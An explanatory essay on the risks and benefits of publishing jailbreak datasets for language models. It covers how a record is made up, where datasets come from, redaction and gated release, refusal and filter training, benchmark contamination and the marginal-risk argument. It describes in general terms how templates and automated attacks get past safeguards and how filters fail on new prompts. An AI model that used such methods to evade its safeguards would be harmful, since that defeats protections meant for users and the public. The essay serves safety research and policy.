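# Publishing jailbreak datasets: research benefit, misuse risk and what is removed before release

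## What a jailbreak dataset contains

A jailbreak dataset is a collection of attempts to make an AI model produce content or do work that its developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to a written prompt. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block text on its way in or out. Researchers, companies and hobbyists keep collections of jailbreaks, and many publish them.

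Much of the material comes from red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual cycle, in which people or programs probe a model for harmful outputs and the developer then updates the model to avoid them. A good description of a weakness helps anyone who reads it. Ganguli's team, at the AI company Anthropic, listed uses for its own data that ranged from building classifiers that detect harmful text to training a model to be harmful on purpose. Usefulness for both protective and harmful purposes is called dual use.

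How much help the data give, and to whom, depends on which parts of each record the publisher includes.

### One record, taken apart

Suppose a company trains its assistant never to explain how to fold a paper plane. An entry in a dataset of attacks on this assistant might look like the one below, which can be printed in full because the folding instructions are harmless.

| Part | In the invented record |
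|---|---|
| Seed request | "Explain how to fold a paper plane." |
| Attack template | A 300-word text that disguises whatever request goes into its blank space |
| Attack prompt | The same text with the paper-plane request in the blank |
| Model response | Eight correct folding steps |
| Judge's verdict | "Harmful", from an automated judge |
| Metadata | Assistant A, version 2; 3 March 2026; contributor 17 |

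The seed request is the plain request before any disguise. Testers need it to check whether the model would refuse without the disguise. In *SoK*, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 100 plain harmful requests, then repeated them in disguised forms. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests. After an attack had rewritten them, the average fell to 25%, sometimes because the model could not follow the rewritten text. Someone with only the 25% figure would credit the attacks with harmful answers that the model would have given anyway. A person with bad intentions learns little from the seed request, because they already knew what they wanted. But a long list can suggest ideas, and a request that names an unusual material or method reveals more than a general one.

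The attack prompt disguises the request. The company's engineers can replay it, confirm the failure and train the assistant against it, and people who build filters can use it as an example of what to catch. Anyone else can paste it into the same assistant and, if it still works, read the folding steps, though one prompt gives them only that one answer.

An attack template removes that limit, because it accepts any request. This makes it the most valuable thing for a developer to know about, since one fix may block thousands of attack prompts, but it also lets a misuser turn one template into thousands of prompts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found five jailbreak prompts that succeeded 95% of the time on the versions of ChatGPT they tested, across a broad set of forbidden questions. Templates are also common in public collections. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a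 benchmark for jailbreak detectors, classifies 2,674 distinct prompts from online communities. Of these, 866 are general-purpose templates with no request in them, and another 72 have a request filled in. The rest include disguises for one particular use, harmful requests with no disguise, harmless or borderline prompts, and notes telling users what to do. A dataset labelled "jailbreak" may contain any mixture of these.

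The model response is what the attacker wanted. Researchers need responses to train classifiers that recognize harmful text and to check whether a judge's verdict was correct. Someone who wants to misuse a response can take it from the dataset without carrying out the attack. The response may be wrong, though. Ganguli's team checked an address a model gave in one conversation and found that it matched no real place. A "harmful" label means that the text looks like an answer to the request, so a dangerous recipe with a mistake in it can get the same label as a correct one.

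The verdict comes from a judge, a person or program that decides whether a response is harmful. Researchers can use verdicts to calculate how often an attack succeeds, and attackers can use them to find the attacks that worked. Verdicts are less reliable than they look, because they can depend on which version of the request the judge sees. Hong's team gave one automated judge the same saved answers twice, once with the attack prompt and once with the seed request. The judge marked between 83% and 94% of answers harmful when it saw the attack prompt, depending on the batch, and between 3% and 18% when it saw the seed request. A verdict is therefore of little use for comparing attacks unless the record also identifies the judge and what it was shown.

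Some judges use a marking scheme, which can itself be sensitive. *GuidedBench*, a set of 200 test cases, pairs every question with guidelines on what a successful response should contain. Such guidelines would list the folds for the paper plane, and for a dangerous request they amount to an outline of the answer. A publisher who removes the responses but keeps the marking scheme may therefore still release much of the sensitive content.

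Metadata records the circumstances of each jailbreak, such as the model's name, its version and the date. Developers can use these details to work out what to fix, but attackers can also use them to choose which model to try. Author fields let researchers study who produces attacks. Shen's team found 28 online accounts that had kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Because these fields can also expose the people behind the accounts, the team reported results in aggregate and did not try to identify anyone.

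"Releasing a jailbreak dataset" can mean publishing forbidden questions, working templates or full harmful answers, and each carries a different risk. A list of forbidden questions lets anyone test a model but doesn't show how to get past its safeguards. A working template gets past them, both for the listed questions and for questions nobody wrote down, until the developer fixes the weakness. A full harmful answer gives readers the instructions without their needing a model, and patching the model can't take those instructions back. A good case for publishing the questions is therefore not enough to justify publishing the answers.

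### Where the records come from

The parts a dataset has depend largely on where it came from. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open datasets on language-model safety published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who created them. Few of the 144 contained natural conversations between people and models.

One way to get such conversations is to pay red teamers. For the Anthropic dataset, 324 crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Each record has the whole transcript, the worker's own rating of the attack's success and an anonymous contributor number.

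People in online communities write jailbreaks without being paid. Shen's team gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, largely from labels users had attached. People wrote these jailbreaks to use them, so the collection gives a fair picture of what people outside laboratories try. It contains only prompts, and the team built its set of forbidden questions separately and ran the models itself to get responses.

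Automated generation produces far larger datasets. Hong's team ran the same 100 requests through every compatible combination of eleven models, twenty attacks and nine defenses, and also ran them without an attack or without a defense. The main part of the resulting dataset, PromptSecurity-Eval, has 166,200 output records, more than four times what the crowdworkers wrote in about seven months. It covers models as recent as GPT-5.2. Each completed run records the disguised input, the response, the verdicts and the settings, so datasets of this kind are the most complete by default.

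Competitions recruit volunteers by making the attack a game. The global prompt-hacking contest HackAPrompt and the online game Gandalf each led to a public dataset in 2023.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that lets different teams compare results. JBB-Behaviors, from the JailbreakBench project, has 500 rows, and its current version dates from September 2024. Benchmarks often start from seed requests, and whoever runs the test supplies the attacks, so many benchmarks fall at the mild end of the range. *GuidedBench*, which includes marking schemes, is an exception.

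### Why publication is hard to undo

JailbreakChat was a website where visitors voted on which jailbreaks worked against ChatGPT. It stopped updating after May 2023, but its prompts had already spread. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) uses 78 of them, Shen's team took 79, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) lists the site among the sources for its 448 prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* then drew on the collection from Shen's team, and a second code-hosting site has a copy of the team's repository, *jailbreak llms*. Deleting JailbreakChat in the summer of 2023 would therefore have done little to take its prompts out of circulation.

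Everyone in this chain followed common practice. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger's team reviewed, 124 had MIT, Apache or Creative Commons licenses, which let others share copies under certain conditions. Fifty-five were available on two hosting sites. Reuse is becoming the normal way to make a dataset. Of the 59 datasets that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before.

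Hong's team built JailbreakDB by merging the datasets that earlier work on attacks and defenses had released and removing duplicates. The single download contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, with 1,094,122 harmless prompts for comparison. Two sources, WildJailbreak and ReNeLLM, account for 58% of the jailbreak prompts. JailbreakDB also includes small collections, such as 1,398 prompts from Shen's team, labeled "DAN", and 447 of the original 448 from *Don't Listen To Me*, labeled "LLMJailbreak". Another 167 are labeled "hh-rlhf", the name of Anthropic's public repository, and came from JailBreakV, another merged collection. To withdraw a prompt now, its original publisher would have to find and persuade the owners of every merged collection that contains it, as well as everyone who had downloaded one.

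Merging also removes context. JailbreakDB has five columns: the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the user's prompt, a label for jailbreak or harmless, the source, and a marker that separates disguised requests from plain ones. It has no column for the target model, the date or the author, so a reader cannot tell from a row whether the weakness still exists. Corrections, like withdrawals, can fail to reach the merged dataset. Twenty-one of the prompts come from an early results file of HarmBench, another benchmark, and from a version of an attack program that predates a documented fix. Five of those come from runs marked as faulty in that file.

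Published jailbreak prompts may lose their effect over time. When Shen's team tried its collection on the ChatGPT version of 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. A publisher can therefore reasonably expect some old templates to stop working. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Any harmful answers in the dataset also remain just as usable to a reader years later.

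A team that publishes too little of a jailbreak dataset can add the rest later, but it cannot undo the release of too much.

### Between full release and none

JailbreakDB's makers released the dataset in full. They acknowledge that the prompts could make misuse easier, but judge that reproducible comparison and better testing of defenses justify publication. They paraphrase the harmful requests used as examples in the accompanying article, but this protects only the article's readers, since the original prompts are free to download.

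A publisher can keep the data whole and restrict who gets it. To get *GuidedBench*, people have to log in and say on a form how they plan to use it, which is called gated access. A publisher can also redact the dataset, which means removing or masking parts of it before release. In the paper-plane record, a publisher might keep the request and the verdict but cut the eight folds.

Records can also be divided by target. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a study of automated attacks, releases full transcripts only for open-weight models and withholds the strings that worked against commercial services, to prevent immediate exploitation. A transcript probably adds less risk for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the model's parameters can retrain it to drop its safeguards. There is still an argument for the reverse policy, since a commercial provider can repair its service but nobody can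 repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The bigger weakness in the plan is that the researchers also plan to publish their code, which may let other people regenerate the withheld strings.

*Red-TTT* (2026), also on automated attacks, publishes less, giving only overall success rates and a few examples with the operational details removed. A developer can learn from this that a problem exists and roughly how large it is, but has no failing prompts to train against. A team that publishes nothing can still send its records privately to the companies concerned, but outside researchers then can't check either the attack or the repair.

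## What open red-teaming data makes possible

Anthropic published its 38,961 red-team attacks in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Ganguli and colleagues gave the arguments they had weighed for and against the release, and researchers can now check some of them against four years of use.

### The 2022 release

The crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say harmful things. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Before releasing the data, Anthropic used those choices to train a second model that scores replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to build safer assistants. Only one version of the assistant supplied this training data, and nearly half of the attacks (17,739) target it. The assistant that was hardest to attack wrote 16 replies each time and showed only the two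 with the best scores.

About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the dataset, and some workers saved time by reusing the same sentence with different words filled in. Reviewers who re-rated 1,000 of the attacks often disagreed about which had succeeded. The team saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff had also found kinds of attack that worked but aren't in the dataset.

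Few others could have afforded to collect Anthropic's red-teaming dataset. Crowdworkers' pay alone came to at least $60,000, at $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations on the main platform, and the team estimated that engineers' time and computing raised the cost at least tenfold. The team gave five arguments for publishing. Given this cost, it argued that a free release would be a public good, in keeping with Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation. It also wanted to encourage openness about red teaming, so that others could learn of failures sooner. It expected the data to have research uses, such as automating red teaming, and noted that other researchers seemed to find an earlier release useful, the Bot Adversarial Dialogues dataset of about 5,000 conversations. Finally, it argued that its own dataset was larger, better annotated and drawn from more capable models.

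Releasing the data also carried risks. People could train a harmful model on it, and malicious readers might find weaknesses that also existed in deployed systems. The text could upset readers, and some personal details might have survived an automatic filter. Critics could also pick out the nastiest examples and cause bad press, though this would harm Anthropic more than the public. The team published no estimate of how likely these outcomes were. As an example of the first risk, it cited an independent researcher who trained a chatbot in June 2022 on posts from a notoriously racist board on the forum 4chan. The case shows that one person can make a harmful model from public data without using Anthropic's. After consulting academics and representatives of three companies, the team judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. It regretted having decided "in a vacuum", with no neutral forum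 for discussing the question.

Other developers later used the dataset as a test. By July 2024 it appeared in the release documents of three of the 29 leading models that Röttger and colleagues checked, which put it joint third among open safety datasets. A companion dataset of ranked replies, which Anthropic published the same year, supplied every question in QHarm, a later test set. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of five sources of safety training data.

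### Teaching models to refuse

To train a model to refuse, a developer needs examples that pair a harmful request, plain or disguised, with the refusal the model should give. In 2024, developers outside the leading companies had few of these examples. Of the 144 open datasets that Röttger's team reviewed, 112 were for evaluation only, and the leading companies kept their safety training data private even when they let anyone download the finished model.

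In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built WildJailbreak to fill the gap, and it is now one of the two largest sources of JailbreakDB. They started from almost 17,000 harmful prompts in two collections of real chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 sort the tricks in them into about 5,700 kinds. Language models then applied mixtures of these tricks to new requests. The dataset has 262,000 prompts with replies, in four groups: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless prompts that resemble each.

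In their main experiment, the team trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed, and another on the same examples plus 200,000 from WildJailbreak. Adding WildJailbreak cut the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 59.1% to 3.1% on plain harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, and from 66.0% to 14.0% on jailbreaks from the collection by Shen's team. General ability hardly suffered, with one test of helpfulness falling from 75.9 to 74.6 and another rising from 5.84 to 6.29. A model trained without refusals is an easy baseline to beat, but WildJailbreak also did much better than the refusals in the original general dataset, which left those shares at 20.8% and 49.7%.

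Older public data helped much less. The team trained another copy on a mixture that included Anthropic's data, and it gave harmful answers to 66.0% of the HarmBench requests, more than the copy trained without safety data. Jiang's team suspects the format is the reason. Those datasets mostly offer two replies to a prompt and mark one as better, and a model that learns to copy the better of two bad replies still learns a bad reply. The mixture helped most against the jailbreaks from Shen's team, where the figure fell to 27.3%, but the mixture also contained data from that collection.

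WildJailbreak pairs its harmful prompts with refusals, so a developer can teach a model to refuse without anyone publishing a harmful answer. Developers also need the dataset's harmless prompts to keep the model from refusing safe requests. A model trained on the harmful half alone refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% after training on both halves. Publishing only the harmless half would still carry some risk, because its 78,706 disguised prompts use the same tricks as the harmful ones.

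Even small amounts of this data can improve safety training. Jiang's team saw a large improvement from 2,000 examples, although it needed up to 60,000 to get the right behavior more than 95% of the time. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which trains models to draft an answer and check it before replying, got strong resistance from 500 examples. Its full dataset adds other kinds of attack to WildJailbreak's, and this improved resistance to two attack methods absent from the training data. A small release that covers a new kind of attack may therefore help defenders more than another 50,000 prompts of a familiar kind, but attackers would also learn the most from it.

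WildJailbreak has become a standard source of safety training data. The Allen Institute for AI, where some of the dataset's authors worked, included it in Tülu 3, a public training recipe that the institute's OLMo 2 models follow. Chang's team, based in Taiwan, used the same recipe to train 150 models. *ReSI* (2026), another method for making models safer, also takes its safety training prompts from WildJailbreak.

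### Training filters

Public data can also train the filters that block harmful prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains the same filter separately on three public datasets and tests each version on all three. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and fall when a filter misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones.

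| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test, the filter trained on data from the same source scored highest, and the other two scored 6 to 15 points lower. The filters had learned something that carries over to unfamiliar prompts. But part of each top score comes from learning patterns specific to one dataset, and users' prompts will not be limited to those patterns.

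Companies with their own red teams depend less on public data. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the security company Sangfor trained a commercial filter on about 200,000 records. Sangfor's staff made most of the records, and the rest were samples from public benchmarks.

### Comparing defenses and checking claims

Public benchmarks let researchers run the same test on every defense and let outsiders repeat it. Without them, outsiders have to trust the results developers report. Röttger's team found that, of the 16 leading models whose developers reported safety results, 11 had results from undisclosed data.

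Public prompts allow one person to test many safety filters. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025), a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten downloadable filters, most of them from large companies, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Overall accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts, which is useful to know before relying on it.

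Chang's team also relied on other people's releases. It took 6,226 test prompts from public sources, wrote no new jailbreaks, and built its models using only public parts. It could then publish a verdict for every prompt, identifying each by its source and number instead of reprinting the text. A group that first had to pay for its own red teaming, at prices close to Anthropic's, would probably never have run the study.

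The study suggests caution in reading such comparisons, because the ranking of attacks can change from one training run to another. The team ranked 91 attack templates by how well they worked on each model. Some of the models had the same training data and safety training, and differed only in the random choices made at the start of training. Among these, the best template for one model was also the best for its counterpart in only 27% of pairs. When the models shared their main training and differed only in the order of the later examples, the figure was 67%. Even a lead of 10 to 20 percentage points between two templates reversed about a quarter of the time from one training run to another. The models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds, a developer can't assume that the attack that worked best on a competitor's model will also work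 best on its own, and has good reason to want the whole collection.

### When the test becomes training material

Anyone who can download a test can also train a model on it. When test items enter a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model's score rises without the model becoming safer in general. Chang's team had to drop some benchmark prompts because they also appeared in the safety data the team was using.

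Researchers often train openly on test sets, partly because few open datasets were made for training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) turns HarmBench requests into between 830 and 1,330 training examples and tests on other datasets. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on 100 HarmBench requests with published attack prompts and tests on 100 different requests in the same format. A good score on the second paper's test shows that a model can refuse new requests in a familiar format, but it is weaker evidence that the model can refuse requests in unfamiliar formats. HarmBench is also no longer a fair test for the models trained in either paper.

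Scores on public prompts can be misleading. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the best filter on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of Young's 145 new ones. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. The filter with the smallest drop scored only 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but little more than a third of the harmful new ones. The gap therefore isn't explained by the public set's larger share of harmless prompts, which most filters classify more accurately.

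Contamination is one possible explanation, though Young accepts that the test can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style. They put requests into plausible professional settings, and some come close to questions an honest employee might ask, so letting them through is not always an obvious mistake. Whatever the cause, a company that chose Qwen3Guard for its public score would have overestimated its protection against these attacks.

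*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines how 26 benchmarks can mislead their users. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, lists the ways this can happen, rates how serious each one is, and awards points for precautions. One of its five scores measures longevity, or how well a benchmark stays reliable over time. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune a model until it passes, so a benchmark earns longevity points by limiting runs.

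For longevity, 24 of the 26 benchmarks scored 28 or less out of 100. Anthropic's red-teaming data scored 5. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scored 75, and the private version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI scored 52. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9.

These scores are expert judgments about precautions, and nobody measured how quickly most of the benchmarks stopped being useful. Private benchmarks were bound to score well because secrecy earns points. AILuminate and BenchRisk also have at least one author in common. McGregor's team compared some longevity scores with how quickly models had improved on the tests, but it had usable figures for only seven benchmarks, which it considered far too few to draw a conclusion. The team doesn't want every benchmark to become private, because researchers need to see individual items to work out where a model fails.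 Someone deciding whether to deploy a model, however, needs a score that its developer couldn't have trained for.

A benchmark can also stay useful if its owners keep replacing the prompts. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automate this in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They run published attack programs on 200 seed requests from HarmBench and keep the 500 attack prompts that work on the most models in a group of four small open-weight ones. On ten other models, the best set succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a sample from WildJailbreak and 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. Once the prompts have leaked into training data, the team can run the process again. A new set that shared no prompts with the first produced almost the same ranking of the ten models, with about four of the 45 possible pairs changing order.

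New prompts only solve part of the problem, because they still come from the same requests and published attack methods. A developer who trains against those methods may do well on every later edition. Zhang's team says the process does not replace red teaming. Choosing the strongest prompts also produces a more effective attack collection than any other in the team's comparison, which is a good reason to publish the process and keep the current edition private.

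### Who needs to have the data

A company can fix its own model using a private report, and publication does not help with that fix. Filter makers could also exchange examples privately if they agreed on terms.

Private sharing reaches only the developers the finder thinks to contact, and nobody has a list of everyone who retrains open-weight models. Because WildJailbreak was public, it could help developers its authors had never heard of. Among the training uses, this is the strongest case for open release, but it covers only prompts paired with refusals, not harmful answers.

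Fair comparison requires testing every defense on the same items, but the developers don't need to hold them. A trusted organization can keep a private test set and run the tests itself. Checking a company's claims is harder to do with private data, because the checker needs access to the items without that company's permission. Young could not have done the same work if only the makers of the filters had held the prompts. Public release guarantees such access. An outside body that controlled the data could also provide it, if it approved critics as readily as partners.

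Groups without money need free data that they can get without having a famous employer. Free access on application would serve most of them, though each application takes time and some reviewers will reject applicants they don't know. The case for full release is weakest for harmful answers, because the few specialists who need them know what they need and can apply for it.

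## The marginal-risk argument and its premises

Researchers who publish jailbreak data often defend the decision by pointing to how much is already public. On this view, what matters is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Material similar to the dataset already circulates.
2. People who would misuse the dataset would otherwise find that material, and would do about as much harm with it.
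3. The release therefore adds little harm.
4. The release has benefits, and they outweigh the harm it adds.
5. The researchers should therefore publish.

The second step often goes unstated. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for attacking AI models that work in the physical world, answers "N/A" to a checklist question about safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models, because it brings together attack methods that were already public. Their earlier publication shows that the methods circulate, but not whether the people who might misuse the platform would have tracked them down one by one.

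### Six steps for judging a release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure. They designed it for open-weight models and based it on threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The last column of the table adapts the steps to a jailbreak dataset.

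| Step | For an open-weight model | For a jailbreak dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse it, for what, and with what resources? | Which part of the record would help, with what task, against which model? |
| Existing risk | How much of this misuse is possible without open-weight models? | How far do people get with older prompts, search engines or models that don't refuse? |
| Existing defenses | What already limits the misuse, such as spam filters or laws? | Do filters already catch these prompts? Has the developer fixed the weakness? |
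| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open-weight models add, given those risks and defenses? | What can a misuser do with the dataset that they couldn't do without it? |
| Ease of defense | How could defenders respond to the added risk? | Can developers fix the weakness, and do the data help them? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the assessment take for granted? | How many misusers would have found an equivalent anyway? |

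Kapoor's team applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. The team rated the marginal risk of open-weight models as low for finding security weaknesses automatically. Attackers had used software to do this for years, the team knew of nobody who had successfully used an open-weight model for it, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems. The team rated the marginal risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone with no skill could now make them with an open-weight model adapted to depict a particular person, and the resulting images had already harmed people.

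Similar tools existed in both cases, so the argument's first premise was true in both. The ratings differed because the image models made the misuse much easier and left defenders with few good responses.

Ratings like these go out of date. The low rating assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense, an assumption Kapoor's team stated explicitly, as the last step of its method requires. Two and a half years later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. It concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, although defenders can use the model too. The analysis comes from Anthropic, which sells competing models, but anyone who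 still relies on the 2024 rating would have to explain why it still holds.

Kapoor's team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The incomplete studies aren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they can't show whether open-weight models add risk. If a publisher reports "no evidence of marginal risk", the reason may only be that nobody has looked for it.

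The team acknowledges three limits of the framework. It covers only known risks. It can show that several parties need to act together, as model developers and social media platforms would against fake sexual images, but it can't make them do so. It also has no method for weighing risks against benefits, or for counting what people lose when a developer decides against release. A low result therefore supports the claim that a release adds little harm, but showing that the benefits outweigh that harm requires separate evidence.

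### From model weights to datasets

According to Kapoor's team, five properties distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can get them, people can alter them and run them on their own machines, and the maker can neither recall them nor monitor their use. Much of this also applies to a published dataset, which people can copy, edit and keep.

A published attack prompt is easier to defend against than a published model when the target is a commercial service, because the misuser has to send the prompt to the provider. The provider may recognize it, block it and close the account, and can also train its model on the published prompts. These defenses do not help when the target is an open-weight model on the misuser's own computer, or when the dataset contains finished answers. A dataset that mixes these cases needs a separate assessment for each part and each target.

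### Two releases that used the argument

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) defend releasing a repository of attack prompts, the models' responses and the judge's verdicts. They had shared the material with leading AI companies beforehand, and they give three reasons for releasing it. The code for most attacks is open, so malicious users can already produce attack prompts. Language models learn from the web, so search engines can find most of the information that the prompts draw out. Developers can also train models on the prompts to make the models more resistant to attack.

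The attack code is already open, which is a reason to think that releasing the prompts adds little risk. The information in the responses can be found by searching, which is a reason to think that they add little risk too. The data's use in training is a benefit of the release, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. The ethics statement contains no estimate of how many would-be misusers could run the attack code or would make the effort.

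Chao's team built the repository partly because many researchers never released their attack prompts and public collections had gone offline. Yet the team considers the repository safe because such prompts are already common. These reasons are in tension, but both can be true, because a researcher needs the exact prompt that produced a result to reproduce it, while an attacker can use any prompt that works. Still, the repository lets anyone, including attackers, load a tested prompt with a single command.

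Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) were more careful in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, where they assessed three parts of their work separately. StrongREJECT is a benchmark with 313 forbidden questions and an automated judge that scores how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions.

The team considered the questions low-risk because each was either already public or similar to what an ordinary person could find on the web in under an hour. The judge's risk was harder to assess. An attacker could use its scores to steer an automated search for better jailbreaks, and the team had not tested how well it would work for that purpose. The team accepted that, in the worst case, the judge would make such searches more effective than existing judges do. The analysis of which published jailbreaks work best could help attackers choose among them, but the team rated this risk as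 low because every technique in the analysis was already public. The team concluded that the expected damage from all three was small and that the benefits of better measurement outweighed it.

Souly's team also used the one-hour standard when choosing questions. A non-expert with a search engine had to be able to write a top-scoring answer within an hour, so that other researchers could publish models' answers without revealing much that was hard to find. A skeptic can test this by timing a search for any question on the list, which makes the standard better than a general claim that the information is already available. But the standard covers only answers. Souly's team says that publishing a new jailbreak carries a different level of risk, since people can apply it to questions outside the benchmark.

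### The same thing, or something like it

"Similar material" can mean the same prompt on another website or a program that would eventually produce one. If only the program is available, releasing the prompts saves an attacker the work of running it, and the amount of work varies by attack. In Chao's tests on Vicuna, an older open-weight model, one automated attack needed an average of 256,000 queries and another needed 34. Having the code for the 34-query attack is almost as good as having the finished prompts, but publishing prompts from the 256,000-query attack saves an attacker a great deal of computing. The most successful attack on GPT-4 took about 1,000 queries on average, not counting the work of preparing the template it started from.

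The marginal-risk argument also depends on the age of the prompts. When Chao's team tested the most popular template from JailbreakChat, it succeeded on 90% of the requests to Vicuna but never on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The team thinks OpenAI had probably fixed the weakness because the template was so popular. Someone searching the web for jailbreaks will mostly find the well-known ones, which developers have had the most time and reason to fix. The existence of old prompts is therefore a good reason to think that releasing more of them does little harm, but a poor reason to think the same of a new attack that still works, which is the kind researchers most want to study.

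Publishing jailbreak prompts can shorten the time they remain dangerous, at least for commercial services. After Chao's team released its prompts, one attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches.

### What collecting and ranking add

A dataset made entirely of public material can still be more useful than the scattered originals. Souly's team tested 37 jailbreak methods on its 313 questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Most of the methods worked badly, and on GPT-4o only two averaged above 0.5, the better of them reaching 0.74. Someone who tried them all and kept the best answer to each question would have averaged 0.95, but they would have needed the collection of methods and a way to tell which answers were good.

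Assessing each part of a release separately can miss risks that arise when the parts are combined. The list of methods looks harmless because every method is public, and the judge looks mostly harmless because it only gives scores, but together they let an attacker do things that the list alone would not.

How much a published ranking helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. Souly's team could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on the full set of questions in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. A competent programmer with the collection and the judge could reproduce the ranking almost for free, so publishing it would help that person very little. It would be far more useful to someone who can copy and paste but can't program.

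A jailbreak dataset is less useful to an attacker when its prompts are unsorted. JailbreakDB doesn't record target models or dates, so someone looking there for a prompt that works today would have to test a huge number of old ones. A list of ten prompts that worked last week would be much more dangerous, even though it would be far smaller.

If bringing public jailbreak material together saves other researchers months of work, it probably saves misusers some work too. The savings needn't be equal, since a researcher comparing defenses needs hundreds of prompts in the same format and a misuser may need only one. But the fact that everything in a collection was already public doesn't show that publishing it saves misusers no work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is stricter than RedPhys and advises against publishing exact attack prompts, reusable templates or the code that automates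 attacks.

### Searchable facts and working prompts

The claim that the same information is available through search engines is strongest for a model's finished answers. If a public web page gives the same instructions, the model's version adds at most some clarity and convenience.

The marginal-risk argument is much weaker for attack prompts than for model answers, and weakest for templates. If a team tests a template on 100 questions and shows that a search engine can answer all of them, the argument supports publishing those 100 answers. It does not support publishing the template, because the template may also work on questions the team didn't test.

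Models also do things that a search engine can't. They write programs, adapt instructions to someone's situation, and keep working on a problem when the first attempt fails. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) give an example from ordinary software in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before they reach users. The model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the weaknesses and built attacks that worked on six recent versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. All the information it needed was public, but there was no working attack until somebody paid for the model to build one.

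The example also supports the other side. A criminal group could easily afford $1,000 to get from the facts to the tool, and the cost will probably fall. As it does, publishing the facts becomes closer to publishing the tool. For some kinds of harm, information was never the main obstacle. Kapoor's team cites two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, and suggests that the harder steps may come later. If so, a jailbreak that unlocks text would add little to such an attack.

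### How far behind open-weight models are

A person who wants harmful help from an AI model can jailbreak a closed model or download an open-weight one with weak safeguards. In 2024, Souly's team argued that the misuse potential of jailbreaks lay mostly with closed models, because the downloadable models without safeguards were less capable. How much this argument still matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

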